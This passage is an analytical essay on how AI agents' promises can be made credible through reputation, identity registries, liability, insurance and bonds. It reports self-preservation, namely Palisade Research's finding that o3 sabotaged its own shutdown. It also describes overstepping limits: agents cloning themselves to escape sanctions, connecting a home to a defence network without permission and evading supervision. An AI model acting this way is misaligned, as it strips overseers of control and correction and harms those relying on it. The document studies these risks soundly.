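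This requires customers to know the retirement date in advance. If they know only that the agent will retire some day, a premium can still keep it honest most of the time, although it will cheat some customer at the end. A developer that announces a model's retirement date may therefore weaken every promise the model makes in its own name. An AI that expects to grow strong enough to need no trading partners also faces a last period, and it may be the only one that knows when that period will come.

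A name can serve as collateral if its holder can sell it. The online summary *Kreps (1990)* (2016) describes how David Kreps added a market in names to his trust game, where honouring trust pays 1 and betraying it pays 2. Each seller trades for one period. It buys a name with a clean record at a price p and can resell it for p if the record is still clean. An honest seller pays p, earns 1 and gets p back, ending with 1. A seller that cheats ends with 2 − p, because nobody will buy a name with a bad record. If p is above 1, honesty is therefore more profitable, even for a seller that will never trade again.

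However, the price of a name depends entirely on what people expect. A name is valuable because the next buyer thinks customers will trust its holder. If customers expect every holder to cheat, names are worthless and holders do cheat. According to the summary, the trusting outcome is the more fragile of the two.

Trade in names also separates the record from whoever earned it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market in which customers cannot see when a name changes hands, and finds no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. *Tadelis (2001)* (2016), a summary of a later paper by the same economist, explains why. If only reliable sellers held good names, customers would pay those sellers a great deal, and a good name would be worth even more to an unreliable seller, who has worse prospects without one. The later paper nevertheless finds that a market in names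 gives sellers near retirement as much reason to work hard as those starting out. Filipovich (2000) is more pessimistic, finding that in several models with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

An AI agent's account, with its passwords and customer ratings, is a name of this sort. Its operator could sell the account or secretly put a cheaper model behind it. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis distinguish a seller's reputation for ability from its reputation for how it will choose to behave. After a hidden change of model, the old ratings are little evidence of ability. They may still be evidence of behaviour, because an operator that has just paid 90 for the account stands to lose that 90 by abusing it. A customer who needs skilled work should worry more about the change than one who only needs the operator not to steal a deposit.

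### The price of a fresh start

Klein and Leffler assume that a seller caught cheating cannot return to the same industry under another name. Friedman and Resnick drop this assumption in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

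If names are permanent, members of a community can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated without good reason in the previous period. If members can change names freely, one can cheat, take a new name and receive the trust given to newcomers. The community could threaten to abandon cooperation after a single act of cheating. In theory this would deter everyone, but one malicious member, or one who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

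A sturdier solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no history. When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates and the established member sometimes cheats. Cheating brings a gain of 1, so to deter it, members must lose about 1 by starting again under a new name. If few members leave each period, established members need to cheat newcomers only about half the time to impose this loss. A newcomer who is cheated loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so the expected loss compared with mutual cooperation is about 1. The established member gains about half a unit on average, which leaves the community worse off by about half a unit for every newcomer.

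Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes. The community loses more as turnover rises. If newcomers replace a fraction α of the members each period, it loses α/(2 − α) of the benefits of full cooperation, which is 1 percent when α is 0.02 and 11 percent when α is 0.2. AI agents that exist for only a handful of transactions would be at the high end of this range, and the honest ones would bear the loss along with the rest.

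On eBay, new sellers accept lower prices, and new buyers wait longer for their goods while the seller makes sure that their cheque clears. The discount on Swanson's new accounts looks like an example of what newcomers give up. Friedman and Resnick show that it is more efficient for newcomers to give something to established members than to spend a long time on low-stakes dealings, because someone then receives what the newcomers give up. By that logic, a new AI agent should offer its early customers a discount instead of completing pointless trial tasks.

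A reputation can't secure more than the agent would lose by replacing its name, so it secures little when names are easy to replace. Suppose an agent that has ruined its reputation by breaking a promise can return under a new name, earn nothing for two quarters while it proves itself, and then earn 10 a quarter as before. With future earnings discounted by 10% a quarter, the breach costs it 9 + 8.1, or 17.1, instead of the 90 it would lose if it could never return. More patience adds little, since even an agent that valued the future as much as the present would lose only 20.

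A registration fee for each new name would make changing names more expensive, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies only one pseudonym for that person in a given community. Encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Other members distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest newcomers have a strong reason to get one, and those who do need not accept poor treatment until they prove themselves. The method requires the intermediary to tell one person from another, so with AI agents it would first have to decide what counts as one agent.

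### Copies, swarms and shared names

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies, and one of these systems connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the agent named in the logs. The original and its copies might count as one agent, as eighteen, or as parts of a larger group that includes the other companies' models.

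Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which traces an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as having lasting and coherent goals. Thin identification is enough for a customer who relies on the reputation of the agent's owner, but one who relies on the agent's own reputation needs thick identification, because losing its reputation deters an agent only if the loss interferes with its goals.

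They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can do as she likes. If instead the twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing Anna is just as useless, because Betty carries on as before, and Anna may even confess to things Betty did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent could exploit the same weakness by cloning itself and getting new credentials after a sanction. The paper compares this to a "phoenix company", a new firm that the owners of an old one set up to escape its liabilities.

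When copies of an AI system trade under a single name, the shared name discourages any one copy from cheating alone, since that would put the others' business at risk, but it doesn't discourage the copies from cheating together. Suppose that 50 copies with the same goals each earn 10 a quarter and could each gain 100 by cheating, and that one breach destroys the name for all of them. A single breach would gain 100 but lose each copy 90 in future earnings, or 4,500 in total. If all 50 cheated at the same time, they would gain 5,000 and lose the same 4,500.

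If each copy cares only about its own earnings, the shared name deters cheating even less. Each copy compares a gain of 100 with its own loss of 90 and cheats, leaving the other 49 to bear most of the damage. Klein and Leffler make the same point about firms whose products buyers can't tell apart. Quality falls because a firm that cheats loses only part of the business its cheating destroys.

When someone copies an agent that has kept forty promises, both copies can truthfully claim that record. The record is good evidence of what either can do as long as they remain identical, but it is much weaker as collateral, because the operator can use one copy to cheat and keep the other's record clean. Customers can protect themselves only by treating the two as one business, which requires knowing that the copies are related.

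Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence on whether AI models treat their copies' survival as their own. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies. The tests are suggestive, but they date from 2025, and a more dramatic prompt could change a model's behaviour for other reasons. They also concern survival, and a model might care whether a copy survives without caring whether that copy can still win customers.

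### When the model behind a promise changes

Retraining an AI agent still leaves only one agent, but it may not be the same one. Suppose an agent promises in January to deliver in April, and its developer retrains it in March. If the agent was acting for a company, the company made the promise and still has to keep it, just as it would if an employee had left. States also remain bound by their promises when their governments change. Arbel and colleagues point out that a corporation survives the replacement of all its parts, and that courts can hold it responsible without knowing which employee did wrong.

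An agent with no principal has nobody else to uphold its promises, so people would have to decide how much retraining makes it a different agent. Arbel and colleagues think philosophical accounts of identity do not settle this. Leibo and colleagues discuss one technical definition, under which an agent is new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored information and has different cryptographic keys (the secret codes it uses to prove who it is). A retrained agent that kept its old memory and keys would then count as the old one. But an operator could escape a promise by wiping the memory and changing the keys.

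A better rule might be that whoever takes over an agent's money, customers or good name also takes over its promises, just as a new government inherits the country's debts along with its tax revenue. The rule would also prevent anyone from using retraining to escape an agent's promises while keeping the benefits received in exchange for them.

The successor would still need a reason to obey the rule. If it inherits a name worth 90 and a promise that would cost 60 to carry out, it does better to keep the promise. If the promise would cost 120, it does better to abandon the name and start again, unless someone can seize the assets that came with the name. A new government cannot abandon its country this way. Customers should therefore compare an agent's outstanding promises with the value of its name, since a name worth 90 cannot secure ten promises that cost 60 each and all fall due together.

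Retraining also affects the agent that makes the promise. If the agent does not care about the future earnings of a successor with different goals, the prospect of retraining lowers δ much as the prospect of shutdown does. Arbel and colleagues raise a related doubt about Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that training produces). The commitment can make a model more willing to accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves still has the model's goals. If those goals depend on a particular conversation or a set of stored memories, keeping the weights may not be enough.

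### Registries for AI agents

Leibo and colleagues argue that human accountability depends on "identity friction", the difficulty of changing one's body, papers and relationships. Institutions would have to create something similar for AI agents. They describe registrars that would issue credentials to agents and could withdraw them after serious misconduct. An agent might need valid credentials to do business at all, so losing them would harm it far more than a bad review would.

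In one version, the registrar verifies the human operator, if there is one, and checks the agent's code. Other agents must refuse to serve an agent that has lost its registration, or risk sanctions themselves. In another version, the registrar looks at who created the agent, who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. A new agent inherits the reputation of its creators, so an agent with a bad record can't escape that record by copying itself. The copy would also need a supervisor and an organisation willing to take it on, and they would share the blame if it caused harm.

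An honest newcomer that inherits its creator's reputation has something to lose from its first day, unlike one that starts with a blank record. But inheritance also exposes creators to damage they did little to cause. In Arbel and colleagues' example, the unclaimed agent in the logs identifies itself as a version of Anthropic's Claude, but the most likely culprit is a user who misused or misdirected it. If every misdeed by a user counted against the developer, the developer's reputation would be a less reliable guide to its own conduct. Leibo and colleagues also consider putting new agents on probation if their operators have a bad record. Friedman and Resnick's results suggest why some burden of this kind may be unavoidable wherever operators can easily create new agents.

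The companies that provide large AI models could enforce a registry by refusing to run unregistered agents. They are a convenient point of control because few companies can afford to train such models. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly available model without asking its developer. Losing its registration would affect an agent run this way only if its customers, banks and suppliers also checked the registry.

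Leibo and colleagues favour credentials that their holders cannot transfer, partly because poor people might otherwise sell proof of their humanity to AI systems trying to escape a sanction. Non-transferable credentials lose the benefit of Kreps's market in names, because an agent about to retire can't sell its credential and so has no reason to keep its record clean. A long-lived operator would solve that problem by holding the credential while the models behind it change. Customers would then be relying mainly on the operator's reputation.

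These registries were still proposals when Leibo and colleagues described them in 2025. In 2026, Arbel and colleagues called identifying AI agents an unsolved problem. Scholars have begun to suggest ways of tracing agents to the people behind them, but have made little progress on telling the agents apart. To address this, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation that AIs would run and humans would own.

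Evidence that public records change behaviour comes mainly from studies of people. Resnick and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Bolton and others in which buyers decided whether to send money and sellers then decided whether to ship the goods. When participants could see each other's past conduct, buyers trusted more and sellers cheated less, though both did better still when they dealt with the same partner repeatedly. For AI agents, Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. It bears on whether agents respond to penalties, but not on whether they would protect a public record. Researchers could test that by having AI agents play Bolton's game with and without visible records, and then letting them change their names for free. If Friedman and Resnick are right, the records would then help little unless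 the agents also learned to distrust newcomers.

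## Promisors too poor to be worth suing

A court can take from a losing defendant only what the defendant owns, which limits how far a customer can rely on a lawsuit when an agent's reputation is worth little. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how people behave when they might cause more harm than they could pay for. His model concerns accidents, but it applies to promises with little change.

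### Why a poor defendant takes less care

In Shavell's model, a person does something that may cause a harm of size h to a stranger. Taking care makes the harm less likely but costs effort. The law makes the person pay for any harm, however careful they were (lawyers call this strict liability), but nobody can pay more than they own. If y is what the person owns, x the cost of the care they take and p(x) the chance of harm at that level of care, they choose x to minimise

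x + p(x) × (the smaller of y and h).

The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. A person who owns less than h can't pay for all of the harm, so they ignore part of it when deciding how careful to be.

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of causing 100 in harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. Someone who can pay in full expects to pay 10 in damages without the precaution and 2 with it, so they spend 5 to save 8. Someone who owns only 20 loses the same 20 whether the court awards 100 or a million. The precaution cuts their expected payment from 2 to 0.4, a saving of only 1.6, so they don't take it. For anyone who owns less than 100, the precaution saves 8 percent of what they own, which covers its cost only if they own at least 62.5.

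A defendant can therefore have good reason to be careful even if it can't pay for the whole harm. But one that owns nothing, like an AI agent today, saves nothing by taking care, however little the precaution costs. Poor defendants also do things they shouldn't. The person with 20 expects to pay only 2 for an activity that causes an expected harm of 10, so they will go ahead if they gain more than 2.

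The threshold is lower if the law makes people pay only when they were careless. Taking the precaution then removes the whole expected payment, which is 10 percent of what the defendant owns, so anyone with at least 50 will take it. However, the court has to know which precautions were reasonable and whether the defendant took them. That may be difficult for AI agents, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes as making decisions that people cannot interpret.

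The same reasoning applies to a broken promise. Suppose an agent promises working software, and a fault would cost the customer 100. Testing the software costs 5 and cuts the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the agent has to pay for faults, it will test the software only if it owns at least 62.5.

Deliberate breach is simpler, because the promisor chooses whether to breach. Damages count towards the expected sanction s only up to the value of what the promisor owns. If the promisor owns 20, s cannot exceed 20, even if the contract sets damages at 1,000.

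Unlike the victim of an accident, a promisee can choose whom to deal with. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argues that forcing firms to hold assets or insurance tends to be undesirable when the only people they might harm are their own customers. Customers who understand the risk will pay less to a risky firm, which gives the firm a reason to become safer. Likewise, a company that knows an agent owns only 20 can pay on delivery or take its business elsewhere. But it would also need to know what else the agent has promised, since the same 20 might back fifty promises. Compulsory remedies have more to offer when a promise protects people who have no say in the deal, such as a developer's promise to a government that it will keep a dangerous system contained.

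### What the standard remedies require

The most direct remedy is to keep out anyone who owns too little. In the example, requiring everyone to own 62.5 would ensure that whoever went ahead took the precaution. But the rule also excludes people who should be allowed to go ahead. Shavell describes a chemical plant where an accident could cost several million dollars but is so unlikely that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would shut out some operators who would willingly pay the $100,000. For this reason he finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. Somebody also has to check that the assets stay where a court can reach them. An agent that can move money in seconds might meet the requirement in the morning and own nothing by evening, unless it had posted the money as a bond.

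Insurance lets a promisor pay for the expected harm without owning enough to cover the worst case. Poor people have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys cover for $100,000, seven tenths of the premium pays for damages they could never have paid themselves. If the law makes them buy it, the effect depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. In the example, an insurer that can check charges 2 to people who take the precaution and 10 to people who don't, so even the person with 20 takes it. An insurer that can't check must charge everyone the same, so nobody with full cover has any reason to take care, including people rich enough that they would have taken care without insurance.

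Partial liability insurance can also make people less careful, because they have less to lose once they have paid the premium. Shavell describes someone with $200,000 who could face a liability of $1 million. After paying $30,000 for $500,000 of cover, they have only $170,000 at stake. If insurers can't observe how careful people are, a minimum asset requirement may therefore work better than compulsory insurance.

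Another remedy, called vicarious liability, is to hold someone else responsible, such as an employer for an employee or a general contractor for a small firm working on the project. It works best when the other party has money and can see and control what the promisor does, because that party will then insist on care. It can fail when companies that expect to answer for others keep less capital to limit what they can lose, according to research by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman that Shavell cites.

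Finally, a regulator can require the precaution in advance, which works however little the promisor owns. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and the rule does not make anyone pay for the remaining risk. In the example, the precaution costs 5 and leaves an expected harm of 2, so the activity is worthwhile only if it brings a gain of at least 7. The person who owns only 20 bears just 5.4 of this cost, so they would go ahead for a gain of 6. Criminal penalties can also deter people who have no money, mainly through the threat of prison, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

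### What happened when Texas made oil producers insure

Oil and gas companies have to seal their wells when they retire them, to stop the wells polluting groundwater and leaking methane. This typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026). A small producer can avoid the cost by going out of business, which leaves an "orphan" well for the public to deal with.

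In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to obtain a bond to cover such costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that private insurers set the premiums according to each firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Boomhower (2019) used state records to study the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Each firm had to comply from its first annual licence renewal after the end of February 2002. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them, over a year in which both faced the same oil prices.

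Many small producers left the industry. Boomhower reports in an online appendix that among firms in business since before 1997, 14.9 percent left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9.2 percent the year before. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the rate rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7 percent. The smaller firms that remained cut their output by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

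Environmental results also improved. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 8 unsealed wells for every 100 leases they operated before the rule, and about 2.5 afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, mostly among small firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

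The evidence on output is the most convincing, because it relies on the assigned renewal months. The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law, so something else might have contributed. Boomhower checked every other change to the state's oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The results fit Shavell's theory well. The rule had its largest effects on the firms with the least to lose, and premiums depended partly on how safely a firm had behaved.

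But the law did not solve the problem. By April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*. One reason may be that companies can sell a well before they have to pay to seal it. The NBER summary describes a study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and those sold to small firms were especially unlikely to have been sealed. Some sales have a more legitimate reason, since small firms can often keep an old well running longer. Still, an AI developer could similarly have a thinly funded affiliate run the agents that make its riskiest promises.

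### Who answers for an agent's promise

Because AI agents own nothing, promisees today depend on vicarious liability or something like it. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, mentioned earlier, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

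The tribunal found that the airline had been careless about its chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decisions do not bind courts.

Whether an agent's promise forms a contract with its principal depends mostly on the agent's authority. Under the ordinary law of agency, a promise binds the principal if the principal authorised it, or if the principal's own conduct led the promisee reasonably to believe that it had. A company that puts an agent on its website to take orders will therefore usually have to honour the orders the agent accepts. The US statutes on electronic contracts described earlier have a similar effect.

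These rules do not fit AI perfectly. The standard summary of US agency law, quoted by Kolt, defines agency as a relationship to which both the principal and the agent assent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that today's AI agents can assent. They describe several other ways someone might be liable for harm an agent causes. A principal could be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. A principal with enough control over the agent could also be liable, as an employer is, for harm the agent does in the course of its work. Or a court could treat the agent as a defective product and hold its provider responsible.

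In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims if they caused harm while acting for users. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company cited uncertainty about liability, contractual protections and responsibility for what AI systems do. This uncertainty matters less to a promisee than to the developer. If the user and the developer are both solvent and one of them will certainly have to pay, the promisee can let them settle which one.

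### When there is nobody to collect from

Sometimes the promisee can't find the principal. Blycha and colleagues point out that the usual technical standards for AI agents can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also believe that people in most organisations are already using agents without official approval, so even an agent inside a large company may make promises that nobody with authority knows about. The expected sanction falls as the promisee becomes less likely to identify the principal, even if the principal is rich.

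Even if the promisee can find the agent's principal, the principal may be as poor as the agent. Shavell's threshold also applies to the principal, so a company with assets of 20 adds little credibility to the promises of an agent with none. The promisee should check the accounts of the particular company making the promise, because a well-funded parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts.

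An agent may also exceed its instructions. Suppose a company tells its agent to order 10 processors, but the agent orders 1,000. If the seller had good reason to think the agent had authority, the company must honour the order. If not, the seller would normally have a claim against the agent, because a person who claims authority they lack is generally liable to whoever they misled. That claim is worthless against an AI agent, which has no legal duties and no money.

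Principals may find it harder to escape responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions and causes injury or damage. Blycha and colleagues argue that enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published for anyone who deploys one to foresee such harm. They expect California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI to test what safeguards AI providers owe the public. The suit, which followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

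Finally, the harm may be larger than any company could pay for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion promises to prevent a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would save the world $50 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $1 billion in expected liability, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it. In such cases liability is too weak an incentive, and people have to rely on rules enforced before the harm occurs.

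### Whether insurers can fill the gap

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Insurers' expertise matters because, in Shavell's model, compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers can tell who is being careful. Texas insurers could look at a driller's safety record. An insurer of AI agents would probably want to know how the principal tests an agent, what the agent is allowed to do and how often it has failed. The insurer would also have to keep checking, since the developer could replace the underlying model the day after the policy began.

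An insurer's capacity to pay is a problem because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims totalling about 1,000, which it can cover by charging each customer slightly more than 1. If all the agents share a model and fail together, there is a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of claims totalling 100,000. The average is still 1,000, but in the bad year the insurer is itself judgment-proof unless it has very large reserves. Real portfolios would lie between these extremes. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary business promises, whose failures are mostly unrelated, than to a promise that a new model will not cause a disaster.

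Blycha and colleagues see insurance as a condition for stricter law. If deployers had to pay for all the harm their agents caused but had no practical way to manage or insure that risk, many might not use agents at all.

A promisee can also buy insurance, as Shavell notes drivers do against uninsured motorists. This protects the promisee's money but gives the promisor no reason to keep the promise. It may also make the promisee less careful about whom it trusts.

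### A reason for the principal but none for the AI

One objection to all of these arrangements is that the agent decides whether to keep the promise, but someone else pays if it is broken. If an agent breaks its word and its principal has to pay 80 in damages, the agent loses nothing. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. Gabison and Xian add that a principal who tries to change an agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as a human would.

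For most agents in use today, it matters little whether the agent itself can be deterred. Making a factory's owner pay for boiler explosions leads to safer boilers, even though a boiler can't be deterred. Similarly, a principal who has to pay for broken promises has a reason to restrict or replace the agents that break them. The promisee also gets compensation if the promise is broken, which a threat to the agent could not provide.

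The objection becomes stronger as the principal loses control of the agent. In the original example, a precaution costing 5 cut the chance of a harm of 100 from 10 percent to 2 percent. Suppose the precaution is supervision, and the agent now evades it so well that the chance falls only to 7 percent. Supervision then saves the principal 3 but costs 5, so even a principal that can pay in full will not supervise. The principal still expects to pay 10 in liability, so it will stop using the agent unless the agent brings in more than that. Liability can therefore prevent the agent from making promises, but it does not affect whether the agent keeps the ones it makes.

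The credibility condition shows the same problem. Suppose a solvent firm is liable for the agent that promised software in return for computing power, and the promisee has a 90 percent chance of collecting damages of 80. The firm then faces an expected sanction of 72. If it controls the agent, the full 72 offsets the temptation to put the computing power to another use. If the agent pursues its own goals and the firm can't stop it, the agent's own expected sanction, s, is still zero, and only its bond and its future dealings deter it. The firm's backing then insures the promisee as long as the firm can pay, but gives no reason to expect the agent to deliver the software.

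## Bonds and escrowed resources

A bond can give an AI a reason to keep its promise, provided the AI is the one that would lose the bond. A solvent firm's backing doesn't give the AI that reason. The promisor hands over something valuable in advance, gets it back after keeping the promise and forfeits it after a breach. The promisee doesn't need to find the promisor's property after a breach, or recognise the promisor under a new name, because someone else already holds the property. So even a new, unknown agent can make a credible promise if it has enough to post.

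Economists often call such property a hostage, after the relatives whom rulers once handed over as security for treaties. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, adds a hostage to the kind of trust game described earlier, in which the trusted player might get 1 for honouring trust and 2 for betraying it. The trusted player moves first and can post something that it will lose only if it betrays the other player. If it values the hostage at more than 1, betrayal would leave it with less than it gets for honouring trust. The other player can see this and trusts it, so both end up with 1 instead of 0. The trusted player has a reason to post the hostage without being forced, since it would get nothing otherwise.

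A hostage can be something other than money. Raub describes an employer who is about to pay for expensive training and fears that the employee will then leave for a better job. The employee could sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early. Or they could buy a house near the office, which makes leaving expensive even though the employer never gets the house. The purchase may also be evidence that the employee plans to stay, because someone who already had an offer from another city would probably rent.

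### Why a promisor might volunteer a bond

Posting a bond can get the promisor better terms. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, models a buyer who orders a product before knowing how much it will be worth. The supplier can make it cheaply with specialised equipment, but the equipment has no other use, so the supplier loses its investment if the buyer cancels.

Suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The equipment costs 10, and making the product costs another 30. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even. The buyer then takes delivery half the time, so the supplier's margin of 20 per sale averages out to 10, which covers the equipment.

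Now the buyer posts a bond of 10, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels. The supplier can cut its price to 40, because it recovers its 10 whether or not the buyer cancels. Since cancelling costs the buyer 10 and accepting costs 40, the buyer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 30, which is 70 percent of the time. The buyer's expected gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5, after allowing for lost bonds. An AI agent that wanted a data centre to install hardware suited only to the agent's work could likewise get a lower price by posting a bond.

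Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied similar reasoning to officials who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the choice such an official faces. Suppose an inspector could earn 50 in another job, can take a bribe of 10, and has a one in four chance of being caught and dismissed to that other job. At a wage of 80, taking the bribe gives a three in four chance of 90 and a one in four chance of 50, which averages 80, the same as staying honest. The government therefore has to pay at least 80, or 30 more than the inspector could earn elsewhere, to deter the bribe.

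The government can recover that extra cost by charging an entrance fee, as the online summary *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016) notes. An inspector who pays 30 for a job with a wage of 80 is no better off than in the other job, but would lose the 30 if dismissed, so the fee works as a bond. If the government repays it as a pension, even an inspector in the last week before retirement has something to lose. A bond can likewise keep an AI agent honest on its last job before its developer retires it, when it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

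### How large the bond has to be

Suppose an agent would gain 50 by breaking a promise, and the promisee could prove the breach 80 percent of the time. If the agent posts a bond of B, breaking the promise costs it 0.8B on average, so B has to be at least 50/0.8, or 62.5, to offset the gain.

This assumes that honest agents always get their bonds back. If the judge wrongly finds a breach 5 percent of the time, an honest agent expects to lose 0.05B. Cheating then adds only 0.75B to the expected loss, so the bond has to be at least 66.7. An honest agent that posts this bond loses 3.3 on average. In general, if q is the chance of proving a real breach and r is the chance of a wrongful finding, the smallest sufficient bond is g/(q − r), and an honest agent loses r times that amount on average.

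| Chance of proving a real breach | Chance of a wrongful finding | Smallest bond that offsets a gain of 50 | Average loss to an honest promisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 62.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 111.1 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

When breaches are hard to prove, a bond can still deter them, but an honest agent might reasonably refuse to post one because it could be wrongly condemned and lose it. If a breach has a 10 percent chance of being proved, an honest agent loses as much on average as it would have gained by cheating. If the judge is as likely to condemn an honest agent as a dishonest one, no bond, however large, deters cheating.

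This may be partly why employers don't rely on bonds alone. The simplest economic theory of employee crime implies that firms should monitor little and set very large penalties, yet they spend a lot on catching dishonest staff. Dickens, Katz and colleagues, in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, find it most plausible that this is because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and harsh punishments damage morale. Someone dealing with an AI agent might not worry about morale, but should still prefer better inspection to a bigger bond in most cases.

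Waiting to get the bond back can also cost the agent money. The figures above assume that the holder pays enough interest to make up for the delay. If the holder pays no interest and returns the bond after one quarter, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the returned bond at 0.9B today. The bond then has to be 74.1 instead of 66.7, and posting it costs an honest agent 10.7, of which 7.4 is for the wait. The agent will turn the deal down unless it expects to earn at least 10.7, so the customer may have to pay more for the work.

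### Who holds the bond and who decides

A money bond compensates the promisee for a breach, but Williamson points out that it also gives the promisee a reason to provoke one. A customer who will receive a bond of 66.7 if the agent fails might withhold a password the agent needs, or complain about a technicality. If such behavior raises the chance of wrongful forfeiture from 5 to 30 percent, the necessary bond rises to 100 and an honest agent expects to lose 30.

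One remedy is to post a bond that the promisor values and the holder does not. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because the other side has less reason to find an excuse to keep her. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be its stored memories or its access to particular tools, neither of which a customer could easily sell.

However, a holder who gains nothing from a forfeited hostage may not enforce the forfeit. The online summary *Williamson (1983)* (2016) objects to the whole theory on these grounds, arguing that the threat's effect depends on whether the holder would want to carry it out when the time came. An agent that had broken its promise could offer the customer a small payment to return its memories, and the customer would do better to accept than to destroy them. If the agent expects this, the threat of losing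 its memories deters it no more than having to make that payment would.

The objection is sound when the promisee holds the bond, but a neutral third party can avoid the problem. An escrow agent that earns the same fee either way has no reason to invent or forgive a breach. It can use a forfeited bond to cover the promisee's actual loss and give any remainder to charity, so that the promisee doesn't profit from a failure. But the agent may know nothing about software, so someone else should probably judge the work. Williamson suggests expert arbitrators for complicated deals, since contracts never cover everything and the parties will argue about the gaps.

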